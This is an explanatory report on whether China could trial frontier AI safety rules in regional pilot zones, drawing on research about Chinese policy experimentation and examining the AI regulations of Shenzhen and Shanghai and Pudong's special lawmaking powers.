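# Could China test frontier AI safety rules in regional pilot zones before adopting them nationally?

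## How China tries policies in selected places first

A pilot (in Chinese *shidian*, "experimental point") is a policy that the Chinese government tries in selected places, under central guidance, before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. The practice is older than the People's Republic, and most of the country's major reforms since the late 1970s went through pilots in some form. Ministries have run pilots on crop insurance, business licences, county budgets and carbon trading, and have now begun to run them on artificial intelligence. This raises the question of whether a regional trial could produce sound evidence about safety rules for the most capable models.

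Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier AI safety rule is a binding duty on the developers of these models, meant to prevent severe harm. For example, a rule might require a company to test, before release, whether each new model would give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that would. A Chinese city could in principle impose this rule on local developers for two years without it applying in the rest of the country. How much anyone would learn from this depends on how pilots work, who runs them and what local authorities may lawfully do.

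### The steps of a pilot

*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) traces the process through nearly 20,000 government documents from 1980 to 2020. An official pilot starts when the central ministry or commission in charge publishes general guidelines. Other ministries or the State Council, China's cabinet, sometimes co-sign them when the work involves several departments. The policy idea may well predate the guidelines. According to VoxChina's *Laboratories of Autocracy*, a summary of research on policies from 2004 to 2020, roughly 80% of new policy ideas began with local governments, and nearly a quarter of those later became national pilots or directives.

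The central government usually assigns pilot sites, though it sometimes asks for volunteers. It tends to pick provinces, and each provincial government then assigns the pilot to particular cities or counties. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning body, has stipulated that sites "should be fairly representative" of the country, because pilots are meant to produce lessons that are useful nationally. But most pilots have run in places richer than average, a bias known as positive selection.

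Each site responds with its own action plan, which covers logistics and implementation, so two cities in the same pilot may run noticeably different versions of the policy. This variation helps officials find a workable design, but it makes the effect of any one rule harder to measure. A better result in one city could come from its version of the rule, more energetic officials or greater wealth.

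The ministry may then add sites in further waves. The average pilot lasts a little over two years. If the central government judges the trial a success, it names some of the sites "demonstration zones" (*shifanqu*) and promotes their experience to the rest of the country. A central document or a law then extends the policy nationwide. If the results disappoint, the pilot usually stops spreading. Wang and Yang found that the government explicitly cancels few failed pilots. A policy may stall because it does not work, it costs too much, local politics got in the way or the public objected, and without an explicit cancellation, outsiders can't tell which reason applied.

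Three of Wang and Yang's examples show how much pilots vary in size and outcome. In 2015 the government began to separate business permits from business licences to make it easier to start a firm. It tried the change in 24 cities over three waves, mostly on the coast and in provincial capitals, and extended it to the whole country in 2018. A pilot of catastrophe insurance for farmers began in 2017, reached 14 provinces in two waves and went no further. The largest of the three gave county governments more control over their budgets. Although it ran for more than a decade and took in 1,246 counties over more than ten waves, it ended in 2015 without national adoption.

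Experimental zones (*shiyanqu*) are areas to which the central government gives broad powers to try many policies at once. The best-known examples are Shenzhen, on the border with Hong Kong, and the Pudong New Area in Shanghai. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, in its *Decision on Formulating Rules of Pudong New Area* (2021), described its aim as a legal system compatible with the district's "bold trials". Wang and Yang point out that such zones exist to explore whole packages of development policy, not to evaluate single measures. If Shenzhen adopted a testing duty for frontier models in the same years as new subsidies, cheaper computing power and looser rules on data, and its AI firms then did well or had few accidents, nobody could tell how much of that came from the testing duty. Many pilots of single policies do take place inside zones, but each needs a design of its own.

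### From land reform to Deng Xiaoping

The Communist Party first worked this way in the 1940s, when it carried out land reform region by region during the civil war. Wang and Yang attribute this to weakness more than method. The party lacked the officials to redistribute land everywhere at once, so it began in selected areas, adjusted its approach and moved on. It called this "from point to surface", where the point is a single trial site and the surface is the whole territory. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann regards this legacy as the best explanation for China's departure from the Soviet model. In *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (2009), he argues that Soviet-type states were too top-heavy to use policy options that came from below.

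These early trials left limited room for discovery because party leaders generally had a model in mind and expected other places to copy it. In the 1980s and 1990s, Deng Xiaoping, who led the market reforms after 1978, and Chen Yun, the party's senior economic planner, made trial before adoption a core principle of government and made the trials more open-ended. The centre set the broad aim, and localities could come up with policy tools that nobody in Beijing had thought of.

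In China, "pilot" can mean a trial that helps the government decide on a policy or one that mostly prepares for a roll-out already planned. In nearly a third of the national pilots that Wang and Yang studied, the central government had published a detailed timetable for national roll-out before the trial began. Such a trial may still reveal that a form is confusing or that inspectors need training, but it is a poor way to find out whether the country should have the rule at all.

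### Experimentation under hierarchy

Heilmann's account of why the method worked has shaped most later writing on the subject. His 2008 working paper, *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, defines the pattern he named that year as a way of generating policy that makes local initiative legitimate while the centre keeps ultimate control. This goes against the common intuition that local experiments do best when the centre leaves them alone.

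Heilmann argues that leaders who want to reform something as large as state industry may know roughly what they want without knowing which policies would achieve it, or with what drawbacks. Local governments can try several policies at once. But a local official who departs from existing rules takes a personal risk, and a policy that works in one county doesn't spread to other provinces on its own. Senior leaders solve both problems. Their speeches and plans give local officials a justification for trying something new, their patronage protects those officials if opponents object, and they decide which results to spread. They can also stop a trial. Heilmann calls the constant possibility that leaders will intervene the "shadow of hierarchy", and he thinks it keeps local trials directed at national goals even when officials bargain, evade or pursue their own interests.

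Heilmann's main example is state-owned enterprises. From 1978 to the mid-1990s, officials repeatedly changed managers' incentives and the formal organisation of firms, but left the firms' protected status alone. Heilmann concedes that this looks wasteful by a narrow standard of economic efficiency, but argues that it changed the attitudes of managers and bureaucrats, weakened entrenched interests and gave leaders experience to draw on when outside shocks such as the Asian financial crisis forced decisions in the late 1990s. The process could be very slow. The Tokyo Foundation, summarising his work, notes that efforts to write a national bankruptcy regime began in 1983 and that the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law came only in 2007.

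Heilmann defends pilots as a means of discovery and persuasion rather than measurement. Wang and Yang judge them as measurement, asking whether the sites resembled the rest of the country and whether local officials made only the kind of effort that other places could repeat. A pilot can do well by Heilmann's standard and badly by theirs. For a frontier AI safety rule, a trial in Heilmann's sense might establish who can run a dangerous-capability test, how long the test takes and what developers object to. Those findings would be useful, but they would not show that the rule makes severe harm less likely.

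Heilmann (2008), in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, also found that experiments worked well in sectors where political elites could gain from new business activity, but largely failed to deliver social goods. In his view, social goods need active supervision by society and strict enforcement by the central government. AI safety rules that protect against a catastrophe are much closer to a social good than to a business opportunity. Their benefit is spread across the whole country and beyond, while the burden falls on a few developers and on the local governments that want their investment and tax revenue. A city therefore has much less reason to test a requirement that might delay AI firms' products than to test a subsidy for those firms.

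This limit has exceptions. Heilmann's 2009 article draws on a study by the political scientist Wang Shaoguang, which found that local trials influenced national policy on rural health care, a social good. Even there, local efforts failed without support from higher levels of government. Heilmann also warns against generalising from one policy field to another, since China learned quickly in foreign trade but very little in its fight against corruption. The success of pilots for business licences is therefore weak evidence that pilots would work for AI safety.

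His account describes the three decades up to 2008, and local officials' incentives have since changed. *The Consequences of Policy Centralization in China*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarises an analysis of 3.7 million policy documents from 2004 to 2020. Before 2013, starting a new policy locally made an official about 8% more likely to win promotion. That advantage later disappeared, and officials who complied faster and more fully with central directives gained a similar one. Central policies rose from about 30% to more than 40% of the policies local governments carried out, and local governments became twice as likely to copy them exactly.

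Scholars disagree about how this has affected experimentation. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, based on two city-level efforts to attract foreign investment, argues that trials have not necessarily become rarer, but that local officials are now obliged to run them rather than free to choose. *Institutionalized trial and error* describes a turn to experimentation that follows formal rules. On either account, a trial of a frontier AI rule today would probably begin with an instruction from Beijing. That could make the rule's effects easier to measure, because sites that apply an identical rule are easier to compare with places that have no rule. But officials whose promotion depends on compliance have little reason to report that a central policy is not working.

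### Three legal routes for a local departure

A ministry cannot create a binding duty just by announcing a pilot. Under the National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a ministry's rules may not add to firms' obligations without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Local government rules face a similar restriction, but a regulation passed by the local legislature is also a sufficient basis. A trial that only invites developers to volunteer can avoid this problem, but a trial of a binding rule needs a legal basis. A locality can depart from the national position in one of three ways.

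- **Ordinary local regulations:** a provincial legislature may regulate a matter on which the state has not yet made law, outside a list of reserved subjects such as crimes and basic taxes, as long as it does not contradict national law.
- **Special-zone legislation:** the legislatures of places with special economic zones, such as Shenzhen, may adapt national laws under an authorisation from the National People's Congress, the national legislature, and Shanghai holds an authorisation to write regulations for Pudong.
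- **Temporary suspension of a national law:** the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, the permanent body that acts between its annual sessions, may adjust or suspend provisions of a law for a fixed time and within a fixed scope.

Suspending an existing law suits trials of something new that the law blocks, because suspension lifts or alters a requirement. A frontier AI safety rule would usually add a requirement, so local legislation seems to fit better. However, most cities without special status may legislate only on matters such as urban development, conservation and community governance, so provinces and special zones are more likely to host such a trial.

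A local regulation has no automatic expiry date under the Legislation Law, though any clause that conflicts with a later national law becomes void. A suspension, however, has a deadline. If the change has proved workable, the legislature must amend the law. If conditions are not yet right for an amendment, the legislature may extend the trial or restore the old provision.

### Three tests of a trial

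None of these steps guarantees that a pilot will yield reliable evidence. Three questions help to judge whether a pilot has done so, and they apply equally to driverless cars, drug licensing, carbon trading and AI.

A trial of a safety rule needs a comparison to show whether the rule works. A city that requires safety tests and then sees no catastrophe has learned very little, since cities without the requirement will almost certainly have seen none either. The trial could compare developers under the rule with developers elsewhere, the same developers before and after the rule took effect, or two versions of the rule. The usual sequence of guidelines, action plans and demonstration zones doesn't require anyone to record what happened outside the chosen sites.

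A credible check of a pilot's results would come from people who lose nothing if the results are unwelcome, and who can see the underlying data as well as the summary. Local officials have careers to think about, and the ministry that judges a pilot may be the one that proposed it. Central authorities can also misjudge results. Wang and Yang (2025), in the published version of *Policy Experimentation in China*, conclude that the central government does not fully allow for the extra effort that local politicians put into trials.

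It also matters whether the rule can still be changed after the trial, because evidence is useful only while the decision is open. A legal deadline helps by forcing somebody to adopt, extend or drop the rule. The rule becomes harder to change if the roll-out timetable was set before the results came in, or if firms and agencies have invested on the assumption that it will stay. Strength on one criterion cannot make up for weakness on another. Even the most careful comparison is of little use if the trial's sponsor can edit the findings, and honest findings come too late if the national law has already passed.

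## Shenzhen's 2022 regulation on the AI industry

On 30 August 2022 Shenzhen adopted China's first legislation devoted to the AI industry. The city legislature had sought public comment on a draft for about two weeks in July 2021, according to China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The final text, Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), took effect on 1 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

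Shenzhen seems well suited to testing safety duties for AI developers because it has unusually wide legislative powers and Tencent and Huawei have their headquarters there. But since 2022 the city has put far more visible effort into the regulation's support for industry than into its safety articles, some of which still seem to lack the detailed rules they depend on.

### How far a zone may depart from national law

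In 1992, the NPC Standing Committee authorised Shenzhen to write regulations for its zone that follow the constitution and the basic principles of national laws and State Council regulations. The city may therefore change a provision of a national law if it respects the principle behind that provision, and under the Legislation Law the city's version then applies inside the zone. For instance, if a national law required a safety assessment only when a chatbot opened to the public, Shenzhen could plausibly require one earlier, but it would have a much weaker case for abolishing the assessment. No statute lists the basic principles, so the limits of Shenzhen's power are uncertain, and the NPC Standing Committee can annul a regulation that exceeds the authorisation.

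Article 1 of the AI regulation invokes this power. According to one English translation, Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), the city made the regulation "in accordance with the basic principles of relevant laws and administrative regulations". This stock formula also opens Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *深圳经济特区河套深港科技创新合作区深圳园区条例* (2025), a regulation for a science park on the Hong Kong border, so its use here doesn't show that Shenzhen meant to override any national rule on AI.

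The regulation had little national law to override. In the official explanation attached to it, the city's legislature noted that China had no national law on the AI industry. The legislature described the regulation as a way to "conduct pilot trials in the AI field" and cited a reform plan for 2020 to 2025, in which the central Party and State Council offices had told Shenzhen to take the lead in AI, driverless vehicles, biotechnology and other new fields. Shenzhen therefore wrote the rules itself, in a field the central authorities had assigned to it.

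### Support for industry outweighs the duties

Of the regulation's 73 articles, 50 (Articles 13 to 62) deal with research, infrastructure, applications and other support for industry, and 10 (Articles 63 to 72) deal with governance.

The regulation's support covers most of what an AI company needs. Article 19 commits the city to spend more on science and technology, and Article 55 adds investment funds and credit guarantees for start-ups. Article 31 sets up a platform for opening public data, while Article 34 encourages universities and firms to share computing power. Article 38 requires city bodies to take the lead in using AI, and Article 43 requires the city's industry bureau to regularly publish lists of uses for which it wants suppliers. Article 46 speeds up approval of medical devices by allowing inspection reports from recognised third-party laboratories.

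The regulation has "promotion" in its title, so it naturally favors industry support over safety duties. The difference in precision between the two matters more than the number of articles on each. Many of the support articles assign a task to a named department, but the main safety articles leave their key terms to later rules or to laws made elsewhere. Article 10 also guides how the duties are enforced by calling for "inclusive and prudent supervision" in line with the principle of encouraging innovation.

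### Trial use of products without standards

Article 44 is the part of the regulation closest to a pilot. It allows companies to try out an AI product or service through tests, experiments and pilot projects if it meets four conditions:

- it is low-risk;
- neither the state nor the city has yet set a standard for it;
- it meets advanced international product standards or specifications;
- it falls outside areas that involve national security, the public interest or citizens' personal safety.

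A new kind of translation device might qualify under this article of the regulation. Without the article, the device's maker could wait a long time for a Chinese standard before anyone was willing to approve or buy it. Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022) opens with this permission.

However, Article 44 sets no application procedure or time limit, and it doesn't name an authority to decide what counts as low-risk. It also doesn't require companies to report results, so a company could complete a trial without the city government learning anything from it.

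The article also covers trials of products, whereas a pilot of a frontier AI safety rule would test a duty on developers. The most capable models could not easily use this route either. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon plainly involves national security and the public interest, and is not low-risk. These exclusions are sensible for a fast-track permission, but they leave the systems that would most need a safety trial outside the regulation's main provision for trials.

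### Risk grades and the ethics committee

Article 66 introduces supervision graded by risk. The city must consider an AI application's level of risk, the setting where people use it and how widely its effects reach. High-risk applications are subject to advance assessment and risk warnings, while low- and moderate-risk ones are subject to advance disclosure and later tracking.

Article 66 could have become a real safety rule, but it doesn't define high risk, name an assessor or set out what happens if an application fails. It leaves the detailed measures to the city government. It also grades applications, which suits a hiring tool or a medical scanner better than a general-purpose model. The same model may draft letters for one customer and search for software vulnerabilities for another, so it has no single use on which to base a grade.

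Article 65 requires the city government to set up an AI ethics committee. The committee is to develop ethical and security norms, publish guidelines and white papers, study the effects of data and algorithms on employment and individual rights, and assess whether the city's AI companies follow the norms. The article gives it no power to fine a company or stop a release. The city's industry bureau handles the committee's daily work. Under Articles 6 and 7, the same bureau oversees the industry's development and drafts its growth plan. This gives the committee access to companies but makes it depend on an agency whose main task is to help those companies grow.

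### What a model developer must do

The regulation covers developers of general-purpose models. Article 2 defines AI broadly, as the simulation, extension or expansion of human intelligence by computers or equipment they control. Article 72 applies to organisations and individuals engaged in AI "research and application", so a Shenzhen laboratory has duties even before it releases a product.

Those duties are light. Under Article 72, developers must follow ethical and security norms and assess possible harm to national interests, public security, commercial order and personal rights. A developer could satisfy this with an internal memo. The article does not require a test for any particular capability, an outside assessor, a report to the government or a delay in release if the results are bad. Article 69 adds ethics training for staff. Article 71 requires providers to explain their algorithms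 in plain terms when the algorithms are used for public decisions or commercial activities that affect the public interest.

Article 72 also prohibits seven kinds of conduct:

- providing products or services that endanger national security or the public interest;
- violating privacy or rights over personal information;
- providing products or services that endanger physical or mental health;
- discriminating by race, gender, nationality, ethnicity or religion;
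- using algorithms for price discrimination or consumer fraud;
- using deep synthesis, the technology behind deepfakes, for prohibited purposes;
- otherwise breaking laws or ethical and security norms.

The regulation sets no fines of its own. Violators face liability under the Civil Code and national laws on security, personal information and consumer protection, most of which would have applied anyway. The penalty clause refers to "the preceding paragraph", which contains the prohibitions. The duty to assess risks is in the paragraph before that, so a developer that skipped its risk assessment would seem to face a penalty only if the city treated the omission as a breach of ethical and security norms.

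Nor does the regulation contain any procedure for finding out, before release, whether a model would endanger the public interest.

### What the city did next

Most of the visible follow-up to the regulation supports industry. The current subsidy rules, Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *深圳市工业和信息化局打造人工智能先锋城市项目扶持计划操作规程* (2026), offer ten kinds of support. One is a voucher that covers up to 30% of what a company spends on AI models, normally up to 1 million yuan a year. Others subsidize industrial applications, conferences and robot sales. Xinhua Silk Road reported that the city had 100 million yuan in model vouchers, 500 million yuan in vouchers for training models, and a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics.

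The bureau has also acted on Article 43 by publishing at least five lists of city tasks open to AI suppliers. The fourth, Shenzhen Municipal Government's *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, includes a task to build a public-services assistant that answers more than 90% of questions accurately and that more than 90% of users approve of. A separate fund pays up to 5 million yuan for an AI product that the city uses. The fund's application guide, Shenzhen Municipal Government's *2025年深圳市政务人工智能开放场景应用专项资金申请指南* (2025), allows but does not require reviewers to consult reports on performance and safety tests.

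Where Shenzhen requires a safety check on a model, it uses the national one. Companies can spend vouchers only on models that have completed a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator. A draft policy from the Longgang District Government, *深圳市龙岗区关于支持人工智能产业引领高质量发展若干措施*, would pay companies up to 500,000 yuan for each model that passes this filing. Neither scheme adds a local test. The subsidy rules also offer up to 1 million yuan per project for open-source AI software, including pre-trained models. The conditions cover downloads, reliability, novelty and licensing, but not whether a model would be dangerous once anyone can download and modify it. Projects in ethically sensitive fields must follow national rules.

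There is far less evidence of activity under the safety articles. Chinese-language web searches found no founding announcement or publication from the Article 65 ethics committee and no detailed measures under Article 66. They also found no inspection or evaluation of the regulation by the city legislature, and no amendment up to 2026. The searches did not cover newspaper archives or products admitted to trial use under Article 44, so they may have missed some activity.

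The Shenzhen Municipal Government's November 2024 plan for science and technology ethics, *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案* (2024), mentions neither the AI regulation nor the regulation's ethics committee. It puts the science and technology bureau in charge of ethics in AI research and the industry bureau in charge of the AI industry. It also provides for an expert advisory committee and a regional ethics platform by 2025, which could build on an existing biomedical review committee. The plan commits the city only to "explore" a mechanism for risk-graded supervision, which Article 66 of the regulation had already made mandatory.

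In February 2026, Shenzhen approved its development plan for 2026 to 2030, *深圳市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (Shenzhen Municipal Government, 2026). The plan uses the same verb, promising to "explore" sandbox supervision, in which companies try products under a regulator's watch, for AI, robots, drones and connected vehicles. Its main section on AI covers computing and models, data, applications and international cooperation.

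### Influence on national rules

There is no clear evidence that any national rule copied a clause from Shenzhen's regulation. The national legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) described it as a framework for safety and development, and an article that general could resemble Shenzhen's text without being copied from it. National measures on AI ethics review followed in April 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces them to national documents from 2022 and 2023.

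Shenzhen's borrowing from national policy is easier to see than national borrowing from Shenzhen. Article 63 lists eight principles for governing AI, from harmony and friendliness to agile governance, which a national expert committee had issued in 2019. The city legislature drew on a State Council plan and guidelines from a national standards committee for its definition of AI. The 2024 ethics plan likewise cites national and provincial documents as its basis.

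Shenzhen reports in its 2026 development plan that 48 measures from its wider reform programme have spread nationwide. So policies tried in Shenzhen can be used elsewhere in China, but the plan does not link any of these measures to AI safety.

### The regulation as evidence

The regulation works poorly as a trial because it applied to every AI company in the zone from the same day, and the city set no baseline or comparison group. Subsidies and the CAC's national rules on generative AI were also introduced while it was in force, so nobody can isolate the effect of its duties. Shenzhen had over 1,300 AI companies in 2022, and Laoyaoba reported a city target of more than 3,000 by 2026, so the group of companies under the regulation was probably changing too. Shenzhen is also far from typical, since it spends a larger share of its output on research and development than any other Chinese city.

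Researchers could have used Article 66 to avoid part of this problem. If the city had graded applications by number of users, for example, researchers could have compared those just above the high-risk threshold, which needed an assessment in advance, with similar ones just below it. Differences in complaints or faults would have been some evidence of whether the assessments worked. This comparison requires published grades and incident records for both groups.

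The regulation is also weak on honest reporting. Article 62 requires a public report every year, but the report covers progress on the industry plan, and the industry bureau that drafts the plan also writes the report. Article 67 provides for "social experiments", but these study how AI affects jobs, incomes and behaviour, not whether the regulation makes AI safer. The city does know how to build evaluation into a policy, since its subsidy rules require the bureau to commission an outside evaluation and use the results in later budgets and policy changes.

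The regulation is at least easy to change. The city legislature can amend it, as it did with its rules on connected vehicles in May 2026, and companies have probably spent little on complying with such general duties. But the regulation has no expiry date or scheduled review, so its safety articles can stay in force unused unless someone objects. The subsidy rules, by contrast, lapse on 30 June 2027, which forces the bureau to decide what to keep.

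Article 66 of the regulation already instructs Shenzhen's government to write measures for high-risk applications, which gives it a legal basis for imposing new duties on companies. Those measures could include a test for dangerous capabilities in certain uses. To cover a general-purpose model before release, the city would have to treat the model itself as an application, which is a strained reading of the text, or ask its legislature for an amendment.

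## Shanghai's 2022 AI regulation and Pudong's special powers

Shanghai adopted its own AI regulation on 22 September 2022, about three weeks after Shenzhen, but it took effect on 1 October, a month before Shenzhen's. Shanghai has the rank of a province, so Xinhua's *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022) called the regulation China's first at provincial level. Since 2021, the city's legislature has also had a stronger power, which lets it write regulations for a single district, the Pudong New Area, that depart from national law.

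Shanghai's 2022 AI regulation puts few duties on companies that build frontier models. A Pudong regulation could probably impose a binding safety duty on them, but many of Shanghai's large-model developers work in another district.

### What the regulation requires and what it encourages

Shanghai's 2022 AI regulation is an ordinary local regulation, so it can add to national law but cannot contradict it. Article 1 of the official English text, *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, 2022), bases it on "the relevant laws and administrative rules". Shenzhen's regulation is based only on the "basic principles" of such laws, the wording used for special economic zone regulations that may depart from them.

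Most of the text promotes the industry. Of its 72 articles, 51 (Articles 13 to 63) cover computing power, data, research, investment and uses of AI, and seven (Articles 64 to 70) cover governance and security. Four of those seven put duties on companies or other organisations:

- Article 67 prohibits six kinds of conduct in AI research, development and use, including providing products that endanger national security, public security or users' safety.
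- Article 68 requires companies that provide biometric identification, such as face recognition, to take technical safeguards and set up systems for managing their algorithms.
- Article 69 forbids employers that use AI in hiring, promotion, scheduling or discipline to set discriminatory conditions.
- Article 70 requires providers of AI-based public services to consider elderly and disabled people, among others, and to offer them alternatives where necessary.

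Only Article 67 clearly applies to developers of general-purpose models. It forbids companies from providing products that endanger public security, but does not require them to check for this danger before release. Shenzhen's Article 72 does require developers to assess possible harm. The Chinese text of Shanghai's regulation, *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例*, has no chapter on penalties, so a regulator would have to rely on other laws to punish a breach.

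Article 16 is the closest the regulation comes to a frontier AI safety rule. In it, the city "encourages" developers or third parties to test models, "encourages" developers to report the results to the authorities if a model affects the public interest, and promises to "explore" keeping an official record of tested models. Because reporting is voluntary, a developer that found its model could help someone make a biological weapon could withhold the result without breaching this article. Any report would go to the economy and informatization department, which Article 6 puts in charge of promoting the industry, and to other relevant departments.

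The legislature could make Article 16 binding by requiring what the article now encourages. Legislators would still have to decide which models the rule covers, which tests count and what result should stop a release.

### High-risk products and minor violations

Article 65 sorts AI products and services by risk. High-risk ones go on a list and undergo a compliance review. For low- and medium-risk ones, providers disclose information in advance and the authorities exercise control afterwards, which is meant to encourage trial use. The article doesn't define high risk, name a reviewer or set out a procedure. It leaves these to separate measures that the city government is to write, much as Article 66 of Shenzhen's regulation does.

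Shanghai's wording suits frontier models slightly better than Shenzhen's. Shenzhen grades "applications", and a general-purpose model has no single application. Shanghai lists "products and services", and a chatbot or paid access to a model is clearly a service. The city could therefore list every public service built on a model above a certain level of capability. The list might not cover a model that a company used only internally, or a free release of open weights, which are trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify.

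A compliance review also differs from a safety test. It would normally check a product against existing rules, so it would catch a dangerous capability only if those rules covered it.

The regulation gives companies considerable room for trial and error. Article 9 encourages any innovative activity that laws and official rules do not explicitly prohibit, and directs the economy and informatization department to explore a "negative list" for AI research and applications. Under Article 65, the city should explore sandbox supervision. The article also allows city departments to draw up a list of minor violations that they will not penalise. Officials would instead criticise or guide the company, or call it in for a talk.

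This leniency is reasonable for a young company that files a form late, but it could make a rule's effects harder to study, because breaches are among the few outcomes common enough to count and a private talk may leave no public record. A trial could keep the leniency and still require departments to log every case.

Article 66 sets up an expert committee on AI ethics. Most of its six tasks are advisory or educational, such as drafting guidelines and encouraging companies to create their own safety systems. The committee must also assess the potential risks of AI in areas such as health and public security. But the article gives it no power to delay a release and no right to see a company's models or data. Without that access, it could examine a particular model only if the developer cooperated.

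### How Shanghai can vary national law in Pudong

In April 2021, the central Party leadership and the State Council called for Shanghai's legislature to have special lawmaking power for Pudong. Their policy document, quoted in *浦东新区人大出台加强高水平改革开放法治保障决定*, an account on the Shanghai justice bureau's website, took the regulations of special economic zones as its model. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress granted the power on 10 June 2021, after a proposal from the State Council. The *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to Authorize* (2021) covers regulations that serve reform in Pudong, and gives Shanghai's legislature the same latitude in making them that Shenzhen has had in its own zone since 1992.

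These regulations have the same status as those of a special economic zone and apply only in Pudong, according to China Daily's *Draft decision on Pudong New Area laws submitted to legislature* (2021). In March 2023 the national legislature wrote the power to make them into the Legislation Law, which gave that power a firmer basis than a single decision.

Shanghai's city legislature passes these regulations for Pudong, whose district congress takes part in the drafting. Under the June 2021 decision of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, the regulations may adapt national laws, State Council regulations and ministry rules. Ministry rules matter most for AI because the CAC and other central agencies have used them to set China's main requirements on generative AI.

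Shanghai must send each Pudong regulation to the NPC Standing Committee and the State Council for the record, and must explain any change it makes to national laws, State Council regulations or ministry rules. The central authorities therefore learn how the regulation departs from national rules, but this requirement does not oblige Shanghai to report later on how well it worked.

The authorisation does not list matters reserved to the central government. The limits come from the constitution, the unwritten "basic principles" and the Legislation Law, which reserves for national law subjects such as crimes and punishments, restrictions on personal freedom and the basic system of foreign trade. A Pudong regulation therefore could not make it a crime to release a dangerous model and would have little scope to control model exports.

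Shanghai also has two lesser tools for trials in Pudong:

- **District measures:** where national law is silent, the district may issue administrative measures of its own after reporting them to the city. The June 2021 decision tells the district to evaluate these measures and propose which of them should become regulations.
- **Temporary suspension of city rules:** under Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *关于加强浦东新区高水平改革开放法治保障的决定* (2021), the city government may suspend parts of its own rules in Pudong for a fixed period, and must then amend the rule or restore the old provision, depending on the result.

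A good trial needs both an evaluation and a time limit. The first tool includes an evaluation, and the second includes a time limit. But neither tool is a sound basis for imposing a new duty on developers, because the district has no general power to legislate, and suspending a city rule normally removes a requirement rather than adding one.

### Could a Pudong regulation bind a frontier developer?

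Shanghai could probably test frontier AI safety rules in Pudong. Suppose it required every company registered there to test whether its most capable models could help someone develop biological weapons, and to send the results to an independent body before release. If no national rule dealt with such tests, the regulation would fill a gap. If a CAC rule set a different test, the regulation could vary that rule in Pudong, provided Shanghai explained the change when it filed the regulation. The requirement would fit easily with the principles of China's national security and cybersecurity laws because it would help prevent severe harm. Shanghai would have a weaker legal case for exempting tested models from the CAC's filing requirement.

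Shanghai may not need the Pudong power, which would help mainly if a national rule conflicted with the duty. Otherwise, an ordinary regulation could impose the duty throughout the city.

Shanghai can also use the power quickly. *用好中央立法授权 以高质量法治赋能高质量发展*, a case study on the justice bureau's website, reports that Shanghai made 18 Pudong regulations in little more than two years. All had fewer than 40 articles, and 13 had fewer than 20. The fastest took two to three months and the slowest well over six. Pudong already has a regulation for driverless vehicles, and a similarly short one could require model testing.

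Developers whom the duty would bind are harder to find in Pudong. Shanghai has divided its AI industry between two districts, according to Fudan University's *Advancing AI as a "Nascent Industry"* (2026). Pudong focuses on robots and specialised applications, while Xuhui, across the river, focuses on large models and has more than 900 companies in that field. The Fudan article places over 60% of the city's registered large-model companies in a single Xuhui incubator, while China Daily's *Key policies give Shanghai AI advantage* (2026) puts the whole district's share at only "more than a quarter". The two figures can't both be right unless they count different things, but even the lower one means that many developers are outside Pudong.

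Pudong's own publicity is consistent with this. *构筑全球AI新势力主场，上海浦东给出AI生长的三组密码* (一行, 2026) reports that the companies the district showcased in July 2026 worked mostly on chips, robots, drug discovery and other specialised products. Of the 61 projects that Pudong's AI seed fund had backed, 26 were applications of specialised models and 14 involved robots.

A Pudong regulation might therefore cover few developers of the most capable models, and those it did cover could move their registration to Xuhui. The city could tie the duty to where a company develops or releases a model, but a developer can employ researchers in one district, train in another province and serve users across the country. A citywide rule would cover both districts and be harder to avoid by moving.

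### City policy since Xi Jinping's visit

Xi Jinping, China's president and Party leader, visited the Xuhui incubator in April 2025. According to the Fudan article, he urged Shanghai to "take the lead in every aspect of AI development and governance" and set an example for other regions. In Heilmann's account of policy experiments, this kind of signal from above protects local officials who try something new. Shanghai's officials could have cited his remarks to justify a safety rule as easily as a subsidy.

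In 2025 Shanghai mostly used its AI policy powers for industry. The city's science and technology commission (上海市科学技术委员会) lists that year's new policy documents under the heading of an improving "governance system", but the documents it names deal with wider use of AI, cloud computing, open source, robots and manufacturing.

Earlier measures to implement the regulation followed the same pattern. In December 2023, the city's industry department issued a list under the regulation, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海人工智能示范应用清单（2023）* (2023). It contains 21 applications for the city to promote, from factory inspection to virtual television presenters. It is not the list of high-risk products that Article 65 calls for. Shanghai Municipal Government's *关于人工智能"模塑申城"的实施方案* (2024), the city's plan of December 2024, also cites the regulation. Its main targets for the end of 2025 were for computing power, open datasets,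 start-up incubators and training centres. Pudong New Area People's Government's *Work Plan for Promoting the Construction of Zhangjiang Artificial Intelligence Innovation Town* (2026), the district's main AI plan for 2026, aims to build a world-class centre for AI applications.

The city helps companies comply with existing rules. The Xuhui incubator has a guidance centre that advises large-model developers on matters from data security to the algorithm filings that national rules require, according to Knews' *贡献"上海方案" 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026). Shanghai had registered 211 generative AI services by 3 August 2026, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026), but this figure doesn't measure whether registration made any of them safer. Knews also presented the risk tiers of Article 65 as part of Shanghai's approach, nearly four years after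 the legislature adopted them, but named no product that had gone through a high-risk review.

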